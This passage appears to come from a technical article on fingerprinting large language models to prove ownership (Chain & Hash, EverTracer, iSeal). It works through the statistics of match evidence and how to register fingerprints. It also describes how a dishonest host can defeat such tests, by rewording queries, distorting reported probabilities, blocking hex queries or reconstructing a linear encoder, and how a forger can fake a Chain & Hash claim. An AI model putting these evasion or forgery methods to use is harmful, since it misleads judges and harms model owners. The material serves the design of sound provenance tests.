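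A host that reports false probabilities is more likely to hide a fingerprint than to create one. As long as the host doesn't know which passages the owner planted, any noise it adds affects planted and unseen passages alike. A positive result is therefore still good evidence, but a negative result doesn't clear a host that controls the reported probabilities.

Hosts can change text too. Russinovich and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the questions sent to a model with a Chain & Hash fingerprint, which lowered the average probability of the set answers from 99% to 79%. When GPT-4o reworded the model's answers instead, only two of the ten fingerprints still worked, just enough to pass their test. They point out that rewording every query is costly, and that a host with a good enough rewording model might as well serve that model. They concede that a host can defeat any test based on text by making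 the model always give the same output. This would ruin the service if done for every query, but a host could do it only for suspicious ones.

### What a matching answer proves

A rare answer is persuasive because a judge can see it and repeat the test. The judge can send the same question to other models and check that none of them gives that answer, without needing a reference model or a threshold.

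Russinovich and colleagues also put a number on this evidence. Before they planted anything, their models gave the set answers with average probabilities between about one in 100 million and one in 2,000. They assume a more cautious one in 1,000 and accept ownership if at least two of ten questions draw the right answer. An unrelated model would pass with a probability of

$$1-0.999^{10}-10\times0.001\times0.999^{9}\approx 4.5\times10^{-5},$$

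or about one in 22,000. A fingerprinted model that gives each answer 90% of the time would almost always pass. The calculation assumes that the ten answers are independent, which may not hold for a model that opens most of its replies with "Sure".

### False claims and how to prevent them

The number above protects a host from an accidental match, but not from a dishonest claimant. Somebody could ask another company's model some odd questions, write down the replies, and claim to have planted them. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to methods such as TRAP and ProFLingo, which don't change the model. An owner using these methods looks for prompts that draw strange answers from an existing model, and others can do the same.

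Chain & Hash makes such claims harder because a hash, not the claimant, determines the answer to each question. Russinovich and colleagues put the chance of guessing all $k$ answers at no more than $(1/256)^k$, which is about $10^{-24}$ for ten questions.

However, their test requires only two matches, and the claimant supplies both the questions and the list of 256 answers. Suppose a forger picks ten questions that the model already answers with phrases such as "Sure" or "Absolutely", and includes those phrases in the list. Reordering the list changes every hash. Each new order gives at least two matches with a probability of

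$$1-\left(\tfrac{255}{256}\right)^{10}-10\cdot\tfrac{1}{256}\left(\tfrac{255}{256}\right)^{9}\approx 0.00067.$$

The forger would succeed after about 1,500 attempts on average, which a laptop can make in seconds. Matching all ten answers this way would take about $10^{24}$ attempts. A judge could therefore require more matches when someone disputes a claim. The judge could also try the questions on unrelated models, which would probably say "Sure" as well.

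An owner can also register the fingerprint before releasing the model by publishing a hash of the complete list of questions and answers combined with a long random number, which prevents anyone from guessing the contents. When the owner later reveals the list and the number, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the owner chose the questions before the model was public.

Registration is just as important for evidence based on probabilities. A dishonest claimant could search for 100 passages that a model happens to predict unusually well and claim to have planted them. For the training-order test, the claimant could sort texts by the probabilities the suspect model assigns and present the result as a training record. The exact p-values from a random shuffle are meaningless if the claimant invents the shuffle afterwards. A hash published before release would rule out both tricks.

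Even a genuine fingerprint shows only descent, not ownership. Suppose one company publishes a model, a second fine-tunes it, and a third fine-tunes the result. The first two companies may both find their fingerprints in the final model. Russinovich and colleagues would settle which company came first by testing the earliest public version of the model. If the first company's fingerprint is already in the second company's model, the first company came earlier. A fingerprint can't show whether the third company had permission to use the model, because that depends on licenses and contracts.

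### Why 18 passages out of 100 can be enough

After Mistral was trained further on Alpaca, EverTracer recognized only 18 of its 100 AG News passages. An unrelated model would match only about five by chance, so 18 matches are still meaningful evidence, although an 18% success rate would look like a near failure for triggers.

If each of the 100 passages independently has a 5% chance of passing, the number that pass follows a binomial distribution. The probability of at least 18 is

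$$\sum_{k=18}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{100-k}\approx 2.2\times10^{-6},$$

or about two in a million. The same calculation gives the following figures for other results.

| Passages recognized | Chance for an unrelated model | Where EverTracer had this result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 35 | None of the tests discussed here |
| 13 | 1 in 680 | AG News, Llama 2 after L1 pruning |
| 15 | 1 in 7,400 | XSum, Mistral after Alpaca |
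| 18 | 1 in 450,000 | AG News, Mistral after Alpaca |

The evidence weakens quickly as the count approaches five. An owner who tested hundreds of services would expect a few unrelated ones to reach ten passages, and perhaps one to reach 13.

The calculation also depends on the 5% being accurate. If the owner set the threshold with only 100 unseen passages, five of them would have passed, but the true rate could easily be higher. With a true rate of 10%, the chance of recognizing at least 18 passages rises from two in a million to 1%. The owner can reduce this uncertainty by using several thousand unseen passages, though this takes more queries.

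The passages may not be independent either. Several might report the same event, so a model that does well on one may do well on the others. If the owner chose the planted passages at random, the reshuffling used in the training-order test avoids this problem. The owner pools the planted and unseen passages, repeatedly picks 100 at random to count as "planted", and redoes the calculation for each selection. The p-value is the share of selections, counting the real one, that score at least as well as the real one. The test doesn't require independence or an exact 5% rate, because an unrelated model's results don't depend on which passages the owner chose to plant.

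### When the fingerprint text is public

The main weakness of EverTracer's evidence is that AG News and XSum are public, so a high probability for a planted passage doesn't show where the suspect model learned it.

The risk of mistaking an independent model for a stolen copy is greatest if the owner doesn't split the text at random. Both datasets come with a training part and a test part. Suppose the owner planted passages from the training part and used the test part as unseen text. Another developer would usually train on the training part alone, so that developer's model would memorize the planted passages better than the unseen ones, just as a stolen copy would.

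With a random split, that developer's model should have memorized the planted and unseen passages about equally well. But the owner also has to set the threshold using the suspect model's own scores on the unseen passages. A threshold taken from another model could make a developer whose model had memorized the whole dataset look guilty.

Unpublished text is easier to defend because, if nobody else had the passages, a judge can rule out another source without following an argument about random splits. The owner should still choose at random which passages to plant and which to keep unseen, since passages can leak and the two groups may otherwise differ in difficulty. An owner shouldn't reuse the passages from Xu and colleagues, because their code and data are public.

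### What a dispute gives away

To convince a court, an owner may have to reveal at least one trigger and its answer, which the host could then block or remove. Xiong and colleagues add that the host could share the pair with others who have copies of the model, and they could remove it before the owner reached them.

With Chain & Hash, a single dispute exposes all ten questions. Every question goes into every hash, so a judge needs the complete set to check even one answer. The owner could limit this exposure by planting several separate sets and revealing one at a time, or by registering a separate hash for each trigger-response pair.

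Fingerprint passages have much the same problem, and the owner can't reveal just one because a single passage proves almost nothing. Keeping half of the 100 passages for a later dispute would weaken the evidence in both disputes. At an 18% success rate, the owner would recognize nine of 50 passages. An unrelated model would do at least as well about once in 1,300 tests, compared with once in 450,000 for the full set. At a 90% success rate, either half would still be overwhelming evidence. An owner who expects several disputes should plant several hundred passages, though this may harm the model more.

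Disclosure can also cause later false positives. If the planted passages appear in a court record or a news report, other developers may unknowingly collect them from the web and train on them. Only the planted half of the random split would have spread this way, so the test could flag an innocent model. The same could happen with a published trigger if its answer appears beside it. After a public dispute, the owner should use that evidence only against models released before the disclosure.

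The training-order test depends least on secrecy. Kuditipudi and colleagues designed it so that an owner could reveal how the test works and which data it uses. A host that knew the order would have no short list of texts to block or unlearn, because the pattern is faint and spread over millions of them. The host could still refuse to return probabilities for those texts.

### iSeal and a host that controls everything

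Xiong and colleagues designed iSeal for disputes in which the host controls both the model and everything the service returns. The owner can reveal one query and its answer without giving away the next. The design requires a trustworthy registration authority and a trustworthy judge.

The registration authority draws a secret key of 32 hexadecimal digits, which gives about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possibilities. A cryptographic function turns the key into the weights of an encoder, a small network that converts readable text into a coded string. The authority also assigns the texts, which in the main experiments came from AG News. The owner then trains the model to turn the coded strings back into the original texts, while the encoder stays fixed and outside the model.

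In a dispute, the judge picks one of the texts, encodes it with the owner's encoder, and sends the coded string to the suspect service. If the reply is similar enough to the original text, the judge concludes that the model is a copy. The judge uses a different text for each dispute, and the model has learned a general way of decoding strings, so a host that has trained its model to forget one pair of text and coded string should gain little.

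iSeal also allows for damaged replies. The model's answer includes a Reed–Solomon code, which adds extra symbols so that the judge can repair errors. In the standard version of such a code, a message of $k$ symbols sent as $n$ symbols survives up to $(n-k)/2$ wrong ones. Xiong and colleagues report a 100% success rate on 12 models against more than ten attacks, including deleted words, synonyms and paraphrasing. Strings made with a wrong key never worked, even when the key differed from the real one in a single place. The cost to the model varied. Mistral 7B's average on a set of language tests fell from 64% to 55%, while Llama 2 13B lost only one point.

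The encoder may be easier to reconstruct than the size of the key suggests. Xiong and colleagues used a two-layer linear encoder in most experiments and prove their security properties for linear encoders. They argue that a few observed input-output pairs reveal too little to reconstruct the encoder. But a purely linear function of $d$ numbers can be worked out from about $d$ independent pairs, however thoroughly it mixes the numbers. The protection would depend on how many pairs the host collects, and a more complex encoder would be safer.

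The queries are also long hexadecimal strings, which few customers would type into a chatbot, so a host could block them without knowing the key. Error correction can repair a damaged reply, but it can't help if the host refuses the query. Blocking these strings would also reject some legitimate requests on a service used by programmers, who do paste hexadecimal text into chatbots.
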